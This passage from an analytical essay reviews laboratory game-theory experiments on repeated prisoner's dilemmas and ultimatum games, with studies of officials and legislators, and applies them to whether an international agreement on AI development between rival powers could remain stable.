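Players in the game were also anonymous, and LeVeck and colleagues promised to keep their names even out of the data. Governments, by contrast, negotiate with rivals they have known for decades while their voters and allies watch. LeVeck and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether bargainers would want to look tough or fair, so publicity could make a negotiator more or less generous than the game suggests.

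Structural theorists of international politics go further and explain what states do by their circumstances, such as the balance of power. The usual assumption, as Hafner-Burton describes it, is that any actor in the same position would make the same decision. LeVeck and colleagues trace the "lip service" view of equity to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the best-known structural theory. On this view, even a fair-minded leader has to prepare for a rival state whose intentions she can't be sure of and whose next leader may be worse. She builds weapons for the same reason a selfish leader would, so measuring her generosity in a game would not help predict whether she builds them.

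Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017), in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, question whether circumstances decide so much. They point out that the Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq but very different beliefs, and only the Bush administration invaded. A structural theorist could reply that the September 11 attacks had changed America's position in the meantime, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs.

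The structural view has a harder problem in open-ended games, which can have many equilibria. Two pairs of states in identical circumstances could end up in different equilibria, depending on what their leaders expect of each other. A structural theorist needs some account of those beliefs to predict which equilibrium each pair will reach.

Doubting that the games apply to states is therefore different from predicting that states will defect. If experiments on individuals reveal little about states, findings that officials are generous and findings that they are hawkish are both weak evidence of how states will act.

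### The disputed questions

These three views and the prediction of defection disagree on six questions:

1. Does cooperation collapse in the laboratory as theory says? Anyone who predicts defection from self-interest should expect it to, at least when players know which round is last. If players are fair-minded, many should keep cooperating as long as others do.

2. Do officials and diplomats play differently from other people? The case for defection assumes that experience makes them more selfish, while LeVeck and colleagues conclude that it makes them care more about equity. Kahneman and Renshon treat their biases as general features of the human mind. For a structural theorist, the answer makes little difference.

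3. Do groups compete harder than individuals? Delegations and cabinets make a government's decisions, but much of the evidence for fairness comes from people deciding alone. Kahneman and Renshon write that people seem more likely to persist with a failing course when a group considers the decision. Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues reply that governments design institutions partly to correct individual biases.

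4. Do rivals believe each other's signals? In theory, an act that an insincere government would find too expensive to imitate should convince a rational rival. But a suspicious government may decide that circumstances forced the act. Prosocial negotiators also have to read signals correctly, or they may turn against a partner who isn't selfish.

5. Is officials' judgment sound? Standard models assume that players estimate probabilities sensibly. Kahneman and Renshon expect errors that mostly favor conflict, and a fair-minded official could make the same errors.

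6. Do results from games carry over to states? If they do not, the experiments neither refute the prediction of defection nor support it, and the case for it rests on theory and history.

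## Does cooperation collapse in the laboratory as theory says?

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested the prisoner's dilemma on two men at RAND in January 1950, before the game had that name. The men played it 100 times for pennies and communicated only through their moves. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes both as economists. Barkley Rosser's account, reprinted by Econlib (2013), identifies one as the economist Armen Alchian and the other as a mathematician. In Rosser's version, the mathematician was the first to try cooperating, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

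The two players, whom Roth (1993) calls Row and Column in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, had unequal payoffs. In each round, mutual cooperation paid Row half a cent and Column one cent, and mutual defection paid Row nothing and Column half a cent. If only one player defected, the defector got one cent (Row) or two cents (Column), and the other player lost a cent. Over the whole game, constant mutual defection would have earned Row $0 and Column $0.50, and constant mutual cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65, a total of $1.05, which is a little over halfway from the $0.50 total for constant defection to the $1.50 total for constant cooperation.

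Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against Nash's equilibrium and for a "split the difference" principle. Nash objected that the 100 rounds were one long game, not 100 separate tests. He agreed that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium but pointed out that grim trigger came very close to being one. With these payoffs, if both men had played grim trigger, Row could have added at most half a cent to his 50 by defecting in round 100, and Column one cent to his 100. Someone who ignores a gain of 1 percent has no reason to start the unraveling. Nash was surprised that the two had cooperated so little: "One would have thought them more rational."

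A single pair of players is weak evidence, but Roth notes that later experimenters have found the same pattern many times, with players earning much more than the equilibrium predicts and much less than they would from full cooperation.

### How much trust cooperation requires

Grim trigger does well against a partner who reciprocates and loses a little against one who never does, so whether a player should try it depends on what they expect the other to do. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other player either uses grim trigger or always defects.

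In a ten-round game, cooperating until betrayed earns 16 points more than constant defection against grim trigger and 1 point less against a constant defector. It therefore pays if the probability that the other player will reciprocate is above 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. (The plan that needed only 1 in 19 also defected in round ten, which earns 2 more points.)

In an open-ended game with a discount factor δ of 0.8, cooperating with a reciprocator is worth 15 and defecting 9, a difference of 6. Cooperating with a constant defector costs 1 point, in the first round only, because the cooperator defects from then on. If *p* is the probability that the other player will reciprocate, cooperation pays when

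6*p* > 1 − *p*,

so *p* must be above 1/7, or about 14 percent. At δ = 0.6, cooperating with a reciprocator is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. The possible gain is now 1 point and so is the possible loss, and *p* must be above 50 percent. For any δ of at least 0.5, the threshold is

*p* = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.5, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, the threshold is 100 percent, meaning that cooperating earns as much as defecting only if a player is certain the other will cooperate.

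Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use this belief threshold to compare experiments with very different payoffs. The threshold also helps isolate the effect of a known ending, because for any payoffs it is the same in a fixed-length game and an open-ended game with the same average length. At δ = 0.9, for example, the open-ended game lasts ten rounds on average, and its threshold is 1 in 17, the same as in a game of exactly ten rounds. If people only weighed the gains from cooperation against the risk of betrayal, they would start both games the same way. Backward induction, however, predicts that cooperation can survive only in the open-ended game.

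### When players know the last round

Economists who had people play several games with a fixed end reached different conclusions about how experience affects cooperation. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that players began defecting earlier as they played more games, as if they were learning backward induction. James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that the first defection came later with experience. In their ten-round games, the share of players who cooperated in round one rose from 36 percent in the first game to 86 percent in the last, while cooperation in round ten fell from 14 percent to zero.

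Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed five such experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a larger one of their own. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games, each with a newly drawn partner, and earned $12 to $35. The game had an easy and a difficult version. In both, each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the partner 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult one. Each student played only one version and one length, either four rounds or eight.

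| Version | Belief threshold | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperated in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

Backward induction predicts zero cooperation in every cell that gives a cooperation rate. This prediction is close to the results in the last round but far from them in the first, except where the payoffs gave even a trusting player nothing to gain.

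Cooperation did unravel, but slowly. Among pairs that got past the first round of the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Cooperation unraveled in the way the theory describes, with each player trying to defect one round before the other.

The early researchers disagreed because students were also learning to play more consistently. Many began erratically, defecting and then trying to cooperate again. With practice they settled on cooperating up to some chosen round and then defecting for good. In the easy eight-round game, 57 percent of play fit such a plan in the first game and 89 percent in the last. As random defections became rarer, cooperation in the early rounds rose, even while students moved their planned defection to earlier rounds. Average cooperation over all rounds combines the two trends,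 so it can rise or fall.

People cooperated more in longer games, and many researchers had assumed this was because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. That explanation can be tested with the middle rows of the table, which show a difficult eight-round game and an easy four-round game with the same belief threshold. Cooperation in round one was statistically indistinguishable between the two. In this comparison, at least, length mattered because it made cooperation more valuable.

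Thirty games may be too few to see where unraveling ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. First-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent in the easy eight-round game, although it was still falling slowly, and it soon dropped below 10 percent in the other three. When they gave the simulated students from the easy game the difficult payoffs without changing how they learned, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. A simulation this long depends heavily on its model, but here the payoffs explain much more of the difference in cooperation than differences between the students do. The prediction that self-interested players will defect from the start requires payoffs hostile to cooperation as well as a known last round.

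### When the game may go on

Experimenters create a game without a known end by letting chance decide after each round whether there will be another. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, the first to do this, found in 1978 that raising the probability of another round from about 10 percent to about 90 had only a modest effect, increasing first-round cooperation from 19 percent to 36 percent. But each subject played only one game per condition, against a programmed opponent.

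When later experimenters let people play many games, the effect grew. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. For payoffs like those used in 1978, they estimate that raising the chance of another round from 10 to 90 percent raises cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a player's first game, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth. With experience, people learned to cooperate more when another round was likely and less when it was unlikely. Dal Bó or Fréchette coauthored the papers that supplied 73 percent of the subjects, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

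Equilibrium theory correctly predicts where cooperation is more common. In the first round of the seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent where it could not. But the 49 percent is an average of very different games: 86 percent cooperated in one of them, and almost nobody did in another.

The belief threshold accounts for much of that gap. It was about 5 percent in the game where nearly everyone cooperated and 80 percent in the game where nearly everyone defected. It was high in the second game because a betrayed player lost eight times what mutual cooperation added over mutual defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when the threshold is above 50 percent, people cooperate about as rarely as in a one-round game, even if cooperation is an equilibrium. Below 50 percent, cooperation rises as the threshold falls, but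 only about a third of players cooperated in two games with thresholds of 29 and 35 percent.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the belief threshold is above one half whenever δ is between 0.5 and 0.6. In that range, a treaty could be rational for both sides and still fail because neither trusted the other enough to start cooperating. Showing that cooperation is possible in equilibrium is therefore not enough to show that repeated dealings will keep an AI agreement stable.

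The threshold is useful only if people have some idea of what the other player will do. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* found that subjects' beliefs about the other player's choices were generally accurate in both fixed-length and open-ended games, but their beliefs about the other's overall strategy varied a lot from person to person. Experience shapes these beliefs. A player whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next game, even though the next partner is usually a different person. Cooperation rates in two groups could therefore diverge just because the groups' initial expectations fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

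People cooperate less when they know when a game will end, as backward induction predicts. In 2005, Dal Bó compared fixed and open-ended prisoner's dilemmas of the same expected length and found significantly more cooperation in the open-ended ones. Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim found a similar difference in trust games, though only after long practice. Open-ended games don't appear to unravel, although Selten and others have doubted that subjects believe an experiment can go on indefinitely. Cooperation always drops close to zero in the last round of games with a fixed end, and Dal Bó and Fréchette find no comparable fall in open-ended games or at the end of sessions.

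### Calculation more than kindness

Few people cooperate when nothing is at stake later, which suggests that most don't cooperate because they care about fairness. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens had subjects choose one move to play if the current round was the last and another to play if it wasn't. Subjects cooperated more when the game might continue. Very few cooperated in the last round, even when they knew that their partner was cooperating in it.

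Anna Dreber and others compared how much people gave away in a dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum with another, with how they played the repeated dilemma. Generous people cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could be, generosity made no difference, and most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Embrey and colleagues cite a 2016 study of public goods games that compared play against people with play against computers. It concluded that much of what others had taken for concern for the group is explained by players misunderstanding how to maximize their income.

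These findings count against the view that fair-minded officials will keep a fair agreement for its own sake, and at least as much against the prediction of defection. That prediction assumes that self-interest makes treaties fail, but in these games self-interest is mostly why people cooperate. Eugenio Proto and others grouped subjects by intelligence test score and had each group play among themselves. When another round was very likely, the two groups started out alike, and the high scorers then learned to cooperate. When another round was less likely, there was no such difference. I take this as some evidence against the idea that more intelligent players defect more, although it comes from one experiment.

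Players also punish defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that constant defection, grim trigger and tit for tat account for most of the strategies people use when they can see each other's moves, while hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally. In one game with a 75 percent chance of another round and little temptation to defect, 35 percent of the strategies subjects wrote down were grim trigger, 30 percent tit for tat and 12 percent constant defection. With a much larger temptation and the same chance of another round, constant defection rose to 47 percent.

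### Mistakes, talk and larger groups

Governments will not see each other's AI programs as clearly as these subjects saw each other's moves. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied this problem by reversing players' choices at random, one time in eight in most versions of the experiment. Subjects saw what had happened but not what the other player had intended. At that rate, even if both players always meant to cooperate, about 23 percent of rounds would contain an unintended betrayal (1 − 7/8 × 7/8). Under grim trigger, the first one ends cooperation for good.

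Subjects adapted by waiting for a second or third bad result before retaliating, or by returning to cooperation after a spell of punishment. The share using tit for tat, or a more patient rule that also began with cooperation, rose from 47 percent without errors to 74 percent with them. Cooperation held up about as well as would be expected if moves had been visible. This kind of forgiveness stops an accident from ending cooperation that benefits both players.

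Cooperation fared worse in other experiments with blurred information. In a 2009 experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette, players saw only a noisy signal of each other's choices, and cooperation and earnings fell as the noise grew. In a 2013 experiment by Matthew Embrey and others, each player learned only whether a joint project had succeeded. Many cooperated at the start, but far fewer pairs were still cooperating in the final round. These results count against the claim that an AI treaty is worthless without perfect verification. But the subjects knew how the errors arose and had no reason to think them deliberate. A government that discovers an undeclared data center can't be sure the omission was a mistake, and the suspicions that Kahneman and Renshon describe would push it toward assuming the worst.

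Players in the 2013 experiment could also propose and agree to a nonbinding plan before they moved. Such promises can't stop unraveling from a known last round, but they can change players' beliefs about each other, which may be enough to sustain cooperation in an open-ended game. At a δ of 0.8 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player should defect if he thinks the chance of reciprocation is 10 percent but cooperate if he thinks it is 20 percent. In most experiments, a subject's first choice predicts how much he will cooperate later. In the 2013 experiment, that link disappeared once the researchers took account of whether partners had agreed to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people may differ mainly in how they react to uncertainty about each other.

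Some theorists doubt that anyone would carry out a harsh punishment, because after a breach both sides would do better to forgive and start again. If so, the threat is empty and only modest cooperation can last. The 2013 experiment tested this by adding a middle level of effort that, on this theory, was the most that players could sustain. Players rarely chose it, though they did use shorter punishments when the payoffs favored them. The option of forgiving a breach did not stop these players from trying for more than the middle level, but neither result shows how a cabinet would act.

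The games so far have had two players. With more, a player who stops cooperating to punish a cheater also punishes those who kept their word. In the public goods game with four players, $10 each and a doubled pot, a player who stops contributing costs each of the others $5. That may help explain why repetition raises cooperation less in public goods games than in the prisoner's dilemma. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal found in 1994 that a 90 percent chance of another round raised contributions only modestly compared with a single round. Volodymyr Lugovskyy and others found that contributions were no higher in open-ended games than in games with a fixed end, although they fell more between the first and last rounds when the end was fixed. An AI agreement between two powers is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that needs a dozen states with advanced chips would be harder to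 sustain, unless it included penalties aimed at the violator.

### When one betrayal can decide the game

In the laboratory, the victim of a late betrayal loses only a point or two. The argument that an AI treaty would collapse depends on betrayals that do far more damage. As the potential damage grows, it changes how confident each party must be in the other's cooperation to cooperate itself, and this happens well before cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

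Take again the treaty in which a breach brings a decisive lead with probability *q*, and suppose that the defector's 5 and the victim's 0 then repeat in every later round. Suppose also that if both defect at once, neither gains a lead and each gets 1. At δ = 0.8, all later rounds together are worth four times the payoff in one of them. Betraying a reciprocator is then worth 5 + 4(1 + 4*q*), or 9 + 16*q*, and cooperating is still worth 15. Cooperating with a constant defector costs the usual 1 point plus 4*q*, for the chance of being shut out for good. Cooperation pays when

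*p*(6 − 16*q*) > (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*q*).

The threshold is 14 percent when *q* is zero, 24 percent when *q* is 0.1, and 50 percent when *q* is 0.25. Cooperation remains an equilibrium until *q* reaches 0.375. If people responded to this game as they do to the ones that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, cooperation would be rare once *q* passed 0.25, but an analyst who checked only for equilibrium would still call the treaty stable.

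Experiments with a known last round raise a second worry, because almost everyone defects at the end, and players start defecting earlier as they gain experience. But that shift took dozens of complete games, and the students saw how each one finished before they played the next. The United States and China would go through a race to superintelligence only once, and laboratory behavior is much less settled in first games. In the ten-round games that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, between 36 and 61 percent of players opened with cooperation, though some of that was probably confusion. A government may be less confused, but it would also have no earlier AI races to learn from.

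An experiment could test the disagreement more directly than any of these do. Players would face an open-ended dilemma in which *q* starts at zero and rises on a schedule that both can see, and each would play it many times with new partners. Those who expect a treaty to unravel should predict that, as players gain experience, the first betrayal will come steadily earlier, until it reaches rounds in which a breach offers no real chance of a decisive lead. If players still cooperated through those rounds after 30 or more games, and cooperation broke down only near the point where the belief threshold passes one half, the unraveling argument would be right only about the final stretch. The remaining dispute would be about how quickly *q* is rising in the real world, and whether governments agree about it.

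## Do officials and diplomats play differently from other people?

An official with twenty years in government may not play a game the way a student does. The prediction that AI negotiations will end in defection assumes that experience makes people more calculating and selfish. Researchers have tested that assumption by having officials, executives and legislators divide money in ultimatum games. They have also asked elites which treaties they would join, and compared how elites and the public react to the same information.

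The ultimatum game tests the prediction only indirectly. The experimenter pays out whatever split the players agree on, so nobody can break the agreement. But the game shows whether experienced bargainers will take whatever they can get, as a self-interested player would.

### Dividing $100

LeVeck and colleagues had 102 American elites bargain online with each other over a $100 prize, and had 132 students play against each other in a university laboratory. They also recruited 1,007 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do short tasks for pay (*Supplementary Information Appendix*).

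Each player first made an offer as the proposer. Next, each accepted or rejected a real offer from an earlier participant, which was meant to focus players on how a specific offer felt. Finally, each named a demand, and a deal required the offer to be at least as large as the demand. The published article reverses this inequality, but the players saw the correct rule on their screens.

Players also made the twenty choices that measure patience and played six versions of the guessing game that measures strategic reasoning.

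| | Elites | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $43 | $39 | $43 |
| Average demand | $31 | $25 | $27 |
| Patient choices out of 20 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Guessed as if at random | 22% | 53% | 52% |
| Reasoned one step ahead | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Reasoned two steps ahead | 18% | 7% | 3% |

Elites demanded more than both students and online workers, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. They offered more than students but almost the same as online workers, so in this experiment they appear unusually generous only when compared with students.

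The money was a weak incentive. At the end of the study, the researchers picked one game at random and paid only its two players, so each elite had little chance of receiving anything. Of the 92 elites who reported their income, 62 earned at least $200,000 a year, and turning down a small chance of $20 costs such a person almost nothing. LeVeck and colleagues found no link between income and demands after accounting for age, but only seven of the 92 earned less than $100,000, so this is weak evidence about the effect of income among elites.

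### Why a selfish player might offer $43

A selfish proposer who foresaw these demands would have offered about as much as the average offer of $43, so that offer need not reflect generosity. Suppose the elites' demands followed a bell curve with an average of $31 and a standard deviation of about $18, the spread that the published figures imply. Elites would then accept a $20 offer about 27 percent of the time, earning the proposer about $22 on average. They would accept a $43 offer about 76 percent of the time, earning the proposer about $43 on average. The best offer, about $46, would earn less than a dollar more.

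Students demanded less, so on the same assumptions the best offer to a student was about $41. Students offered $39 on average. Both groups offered close to what a selfish player with a good sense of the other side would have offered. LeVeck and colleagues similarly suggest that elites have learned what other elites demand, and that their higher offers may be a rational response.

The demands are the real departure from self-interest, because in this version of the game a high demand can only make the responder lose deals that would have paid something. High demands don't necessarily show that the responder cares about fairness, though many people interpret them that way. Spite, culture or habits learned from other people could also produce them, and LeVeck and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Yamagishi and others that found no link between rejecting low offers and behaving generously or cooperatively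 in other games.

A self-interested person could also learn that habit over a career. Someone who bargains with the same people for twenty years may benefit from a reputation for refusing bad deals, and may keep refusing them in an anonymous game, where reputation has no effect. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that elites bargain as a selfish player would in a single anonymous game, but it does not show that they are unselfish when they bargain for their governments.

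### Fairer deals and more breakdowns

A responder who demands more can get better deals but fewer of them. Suppose she meets four proposers who each have $100 to split, and they offer her $20, $30, $40 and $50. If she demands at least $25, she makes three deals and gets $40 on average from each. If she demands at least $35, she makes two deals and gets $45 on average. Her deals are closer to an even split, but she earns $90 in total instead of $120, and the proposers together earn $110 instead of $180.

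Now suppose the proposers know she will demand $35, so the two who would have offered $20 and $30 offer $40 instead. All four deals succeed, and she earns $170. A high demand can thus make agreements fairer without causing breakdowns if the other side expects it, but it makes deals fail if it comes as a surprise.

The elites seem to have expected one another's demands. If offers and demands followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, about 29 percent of random pairs of elites would fail to agree, compared with 27 percent of pairs of students and 24 percent of pairs of online workers. Bell curves are a crude model because many people choose an even split, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages. The comparison suggests that elites' higher offers prevented most of the extra disagreements that their higher demands would have caused.

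By the same calculation, elite responders facing student proposers would have had a failure rate of about 37 percent. Breakdowns become more common when the two sides have different ideas of a normal offer, even if members of each side usually reach agreement with one another. Two governments whose officials trained in different systems could have this problem.

Unlike players of an ultimatum game, international negotiators can also refuse an offer and come back the next year, so a high demand may only delay an agreement rather than prevent it. LeVeck and colleagues point out that the poorest and most vulnerable countries have been willing to reject climate agreements that did not handle adaptation funding fairly. How much harm a delay does depends on how quickly the underlying problem gets worse.

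### Patience, strategy and experience

LeVeck and colleagues expected patient people to demand less, because the prize would arrive in the future and people who cared more about the future should be more eager to secure a deal. They also expected good strategic reasoners to demand less, because they should notice that a lower demand never does worse. Both expectations held for individuals. Among students and elites together, each additional patient choice went with a demand about 50 cents lower. People who reasoned one step ahead demanded about $6 less than those who guessed as if at random, and those who reasoned two steps ahead demanded about $8 less. The online workers showed the same pattern.

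Elites made four more patient choices than students, which predicts a demand about $2 lower, and their better strategic reasoning predicts a further $2 reduction. But they demanded $6 more than students, so something else must have raised their demands by about $10.

LeVeck and colleagues think experience explains the difference. Among the elites, those with more years in their field demanded and offered more. Older people in general might drive a harder bargain, so the researchers checked whether age had the same effect on the online workers. They estimated that a 60-year-old elite would demand about $10 more than a 40-year-old elite, while the difference between online workers of those ages would be less than $2.

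This evidence for experience has several weaknesses. The survey asked how long people had worked in their current field, but a corporate strategist can spend decades in a field without negotiating much. Years of experience rose almost in line with age among the elites, who averaged 51 years old. The online workers averaged 32, and few were as old as a typical elite.

When the researchers also adjusted for age, the gap between elites and students reversed. Elites were estimated to demand about $13 less than students of the same age. After a further adjustment for patience and reasoning, the gap was about $3 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results do not establish that elites differ from students only because they are older. Hardly any of the students were older than their early twenties, so the adjustment assumes that students would become tougher bargainers with age at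 the same rate as elites, and the results for online workers suggest that they would not.

Each person also played only once, so nobody observed whether an individual's demands rose over time. Learning or selection could explain the pattern, as the evolutionary models suggest, but people who started their careers in the 1980s may always have bargained differently. LeVeck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether experience causes the higher demands.

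Whichever explanation is right, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if experience pushed people toward the textbook strategy. Formal training didn't seem to push them toward it either. Online workers who said they had never taken a course in game theory or strategic decision-making demanded $26.94 on average, compared with $26.76 for all the online workers.

### Legislators in five countries

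Most of the elites in LeVeck and colleagues' study had never held elected office, and all of them bargained with people like themselves. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) had 1,109 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States play the ultimatum game over an imaginary 1,000 euros, dollars or francs.

On average, the politicians offered 54 percent of the money and demanded 26 percent. In earlier reviews of ultimatum games in industrialized societies, ordinary people offered 40 to 43 percent on average. The politicians' average offers ranged from 48 percent in Switzerland to 56 percent in the United States. Their average demands were mostly between 25 and 30 percent, about what ordinary people demand, although German politicians demanded 35 percent.

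These politicians therefore seem more generous and less demanding than LeVeck and colleagues' elites. Much of that contrast comes from who they were playing. The researchers randomly told some politicians that the other player was a citizen and others that it was a fellow politician. They also randomly varied whether this player belonged to or supported the politician's own party or an opposing one. The table gives the average amounts out of 1,000 and the gap between them.

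| Other player | Offer | Demand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, same party | 643 | 171 | 472 |
| Citizen, opposing party | 527 | 276 | 251 |
| Politician, same party | 505 | 294 | 211 |
| Politician, opposing party | 449 | 343 | 106 |

The politicians were very generous to citizens, particularly their own supporters, perhaps because giving things to voters is part of their job. With each other they behaved much more like LeVeck and colleagues' elites, who offered 43 percent and demanded at least 31 percent. The two experiments therefore agree more closely than their overall averages do, and together they give some reason to think elites expect to split things fairly evenly with their peers.

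Party loyalty made agreement harder. The gap between what politicians would offer and the least they would accept was half as large with a member of an opposing party as with someone from their own, so smaller differences between individuals could prevent a deal. Sheffer and colleagues did not test foreign counterparts, but one might expect politicians to treat officials from a rival power no better than members of a rival party at home.

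Sheffer and colleagues cannot say why party mattered. The politicians may have thought their own side deserved more or was more trustworthy. The researchers are more confident about why the splits were generally even, arguing that legislatures teach politicians to work together, since those who offered almost nothing, or who lost most deals out of spite, would find it hard to keep cooperating. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of non-legislators from the same countries playing the same game, so the politicians could have been like this before their first election.

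The comparison with ordinary people is also inexact. The 40 to 43 percent comes from other researchers' experiments. Many of these used different procedures, and their players usually knew nothing about each other's politics. The use of imaginary money may not matter much, since Sheffer and colleagues cite several studies that found little difference between real and hypothetical stakes in ultimatum games. But politicians give up nothing by being generous to a colleague with imaginary money, and they have more reason than most people to want to look fair.

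The American politicians made the most generous offers of all, even though they took the survey online and alone. Politicians in four of the other countries had an interviewer in the room, which might have made them try harder to look fair.

Another problem is that few of the invited American officials took part. The researchers sent 21,970 invitations to municipal, county and state officials, and only 625 people participated. The response rate was 3.7 percent among municipal officials, 3.1 percent among county officials and 1.5 percent among state legislators. People who answer an academic survey may be more cooperative than those who ignore it, and Americans make up more than half of the sample. In Belgium, between 59 and 85 percent of the members of each parliament took part, and they offered 54 percent on average. If volunteering explained the generosity, we would expect the Belgians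 to have offered clearly less than the Americans, but they offered only 2 percentage points less.

Most of the American participants ran towns and counties, so their behavior is weak evidence about people who negotiate with foreign governments. All five countries are stable democracies, and Sheffer and colleagues note that politicians in authoritarian systems might play differently. An American who negotiates with Chinese officials can learn something from these games about how her own side is likely to behave, but much less about the Chinese side.

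### Choosing which treaties to join

In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues measured the patience and strategic reasoning of 92 American policy elites and 509 students, then asked them about trade agreements. Patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many member countries, which offered larger long-term benefits. So were people who were good at anticipating others' responses over several rounds of a strategic game.

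Participants were more willing to ratify a treaty that had an enforcement mechanism. Skill at strategic reasoning had twice as large an effect, and better reasoners were particularly likely to favor ratification. In a trade agreement whose members gain more as others join and comply, someone who thinks a few steps ahead can see that others have a reason to join, and that she therefore has one too.

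The students and the elites showed similar patterns, and the researchers conclude that students can sometimes stand in for elites in such experiments. This evidence suggests that elites differ as a group partly because more of them are patient and strategic, so a student with those traits would resemble them. That explanation fits the treaty results but not the ultimatum game, where elites' patience and skill should have lowered their demands.

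Hafner-Burton and colleagues' survey experiment on false promises found that 95 American elites were wary of joining a trade agreement their own country might break. It also gives some evidence of what deterred them. In the version with enforcement, an independent body "promptly and credibly punishes any country that does not comply". Each person chose one of five ranges for the chance that they would join, such as 61 to 80 percent, and chose again after the researchers told them the risk of default.

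Before they heard about the risk, 61 of the 95 elites put their chance of joining above 60 percent. Afterward, 36 did. (The published figures are labeled as percentages, but each row adds up to 95, so they appear to be numbers of people.) The average estimate fell by roughly 15 percentage points. The fall was about 3 points larger when the agreement had an enforcement mechanism, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

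The prospect of default did not put elites off the enforced treaty much more than the unenforced one. Hafner-Burton and colleagues therefore think the elites were worried about their country's reputation or later retaliation by other governments, rather than formal punishment. Both kinds of harm would come slowly, which may be why the more patient elites were warier. The most patient reduced their chance of joining by about 11 points more than the least patient, even after the researchers accounted for each person's aversion to risk.

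The researchers may have encouraged this concern about reputation. After announcing the risk of default, they reminded everyone that failing to comply could reduce their country's credibility. They wanted all the elites to have the same considerations in mind, so that any additional effect of formal enforcement would stand out. But because of the reminder, the experiment can't show whether elites would have thought about credibility on their own. Asking the same question before and after the announcement also makes it fairly obvious which way a responsible person's answer should move. Anonymity may have reduced the pressure to answer that way without removing it.

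Leaders may dislike making a false promise and still think membership is worth it. The European Union joined the World Trade Organization even though its existing ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle probably violated the organization's new food-safety rules, and a ruling in one of the organization's first major disputes confirmed that it did. A survey can measure the dislike more easily than how often other considerations outweigh it.

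The 2017 experiment gives some evidence that American elites take promises seriously. It included no students or members of the public, so it doesn't show whether elites take promises more seriously than other people do.

### Elites and the public given the same information

Political scientists have often run the same experiment on both elites and ordinary people. Joshua Kertzer compared how the two groups responded to 162 treatments from such experiments, each a piece of information or a change in a scenario that researchers varied at random. Elites and ordinary people reacted differently to 39 of the treatments, or 24 percent. Some differences will appear by chance across so many tests, and after Kertzer corrected for this, 19 remained, or 12 percent.

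Kertzer compared reactions to treatments, so his finding is compatible with large differences between elites and the public. Suppose news of a risk of default lowers elites' willingness to join a treaty from 70 percent to 55 and the public's from 50 percent to 35. Kertzer's comparison would treat the two groups as the same because both fell by 15 points, although elites were 20 points more willing before and after the news. LeVeck and colleagues compared the levels of offers and demands, so their result and Kertzer's can both be right.

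Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked how much Kertzer's conclusion depends on which treatments he included. They removed 23 treatments, most of which were placebos, unrelated to politics, or only checks of whether participants had noticed something. They then combined nearly identical treatments from the same study, which left 90. Elites and the public responded differently to 21 of these, or 23 percent, after the correction for chance. The average size of the difference hardly changed, and they conclude that Kertzer's main claim survives.

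They have a more serious doubt about what the claim means. Only 28 of the treatments had a detectable effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. If a scenario changes nobody's mind, the two groups will look alike however different they are. Perhaps participants weren't paying attention, or the samples were too small. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average study in political science has only an 11 percent chance of detecting the effect it tests for.

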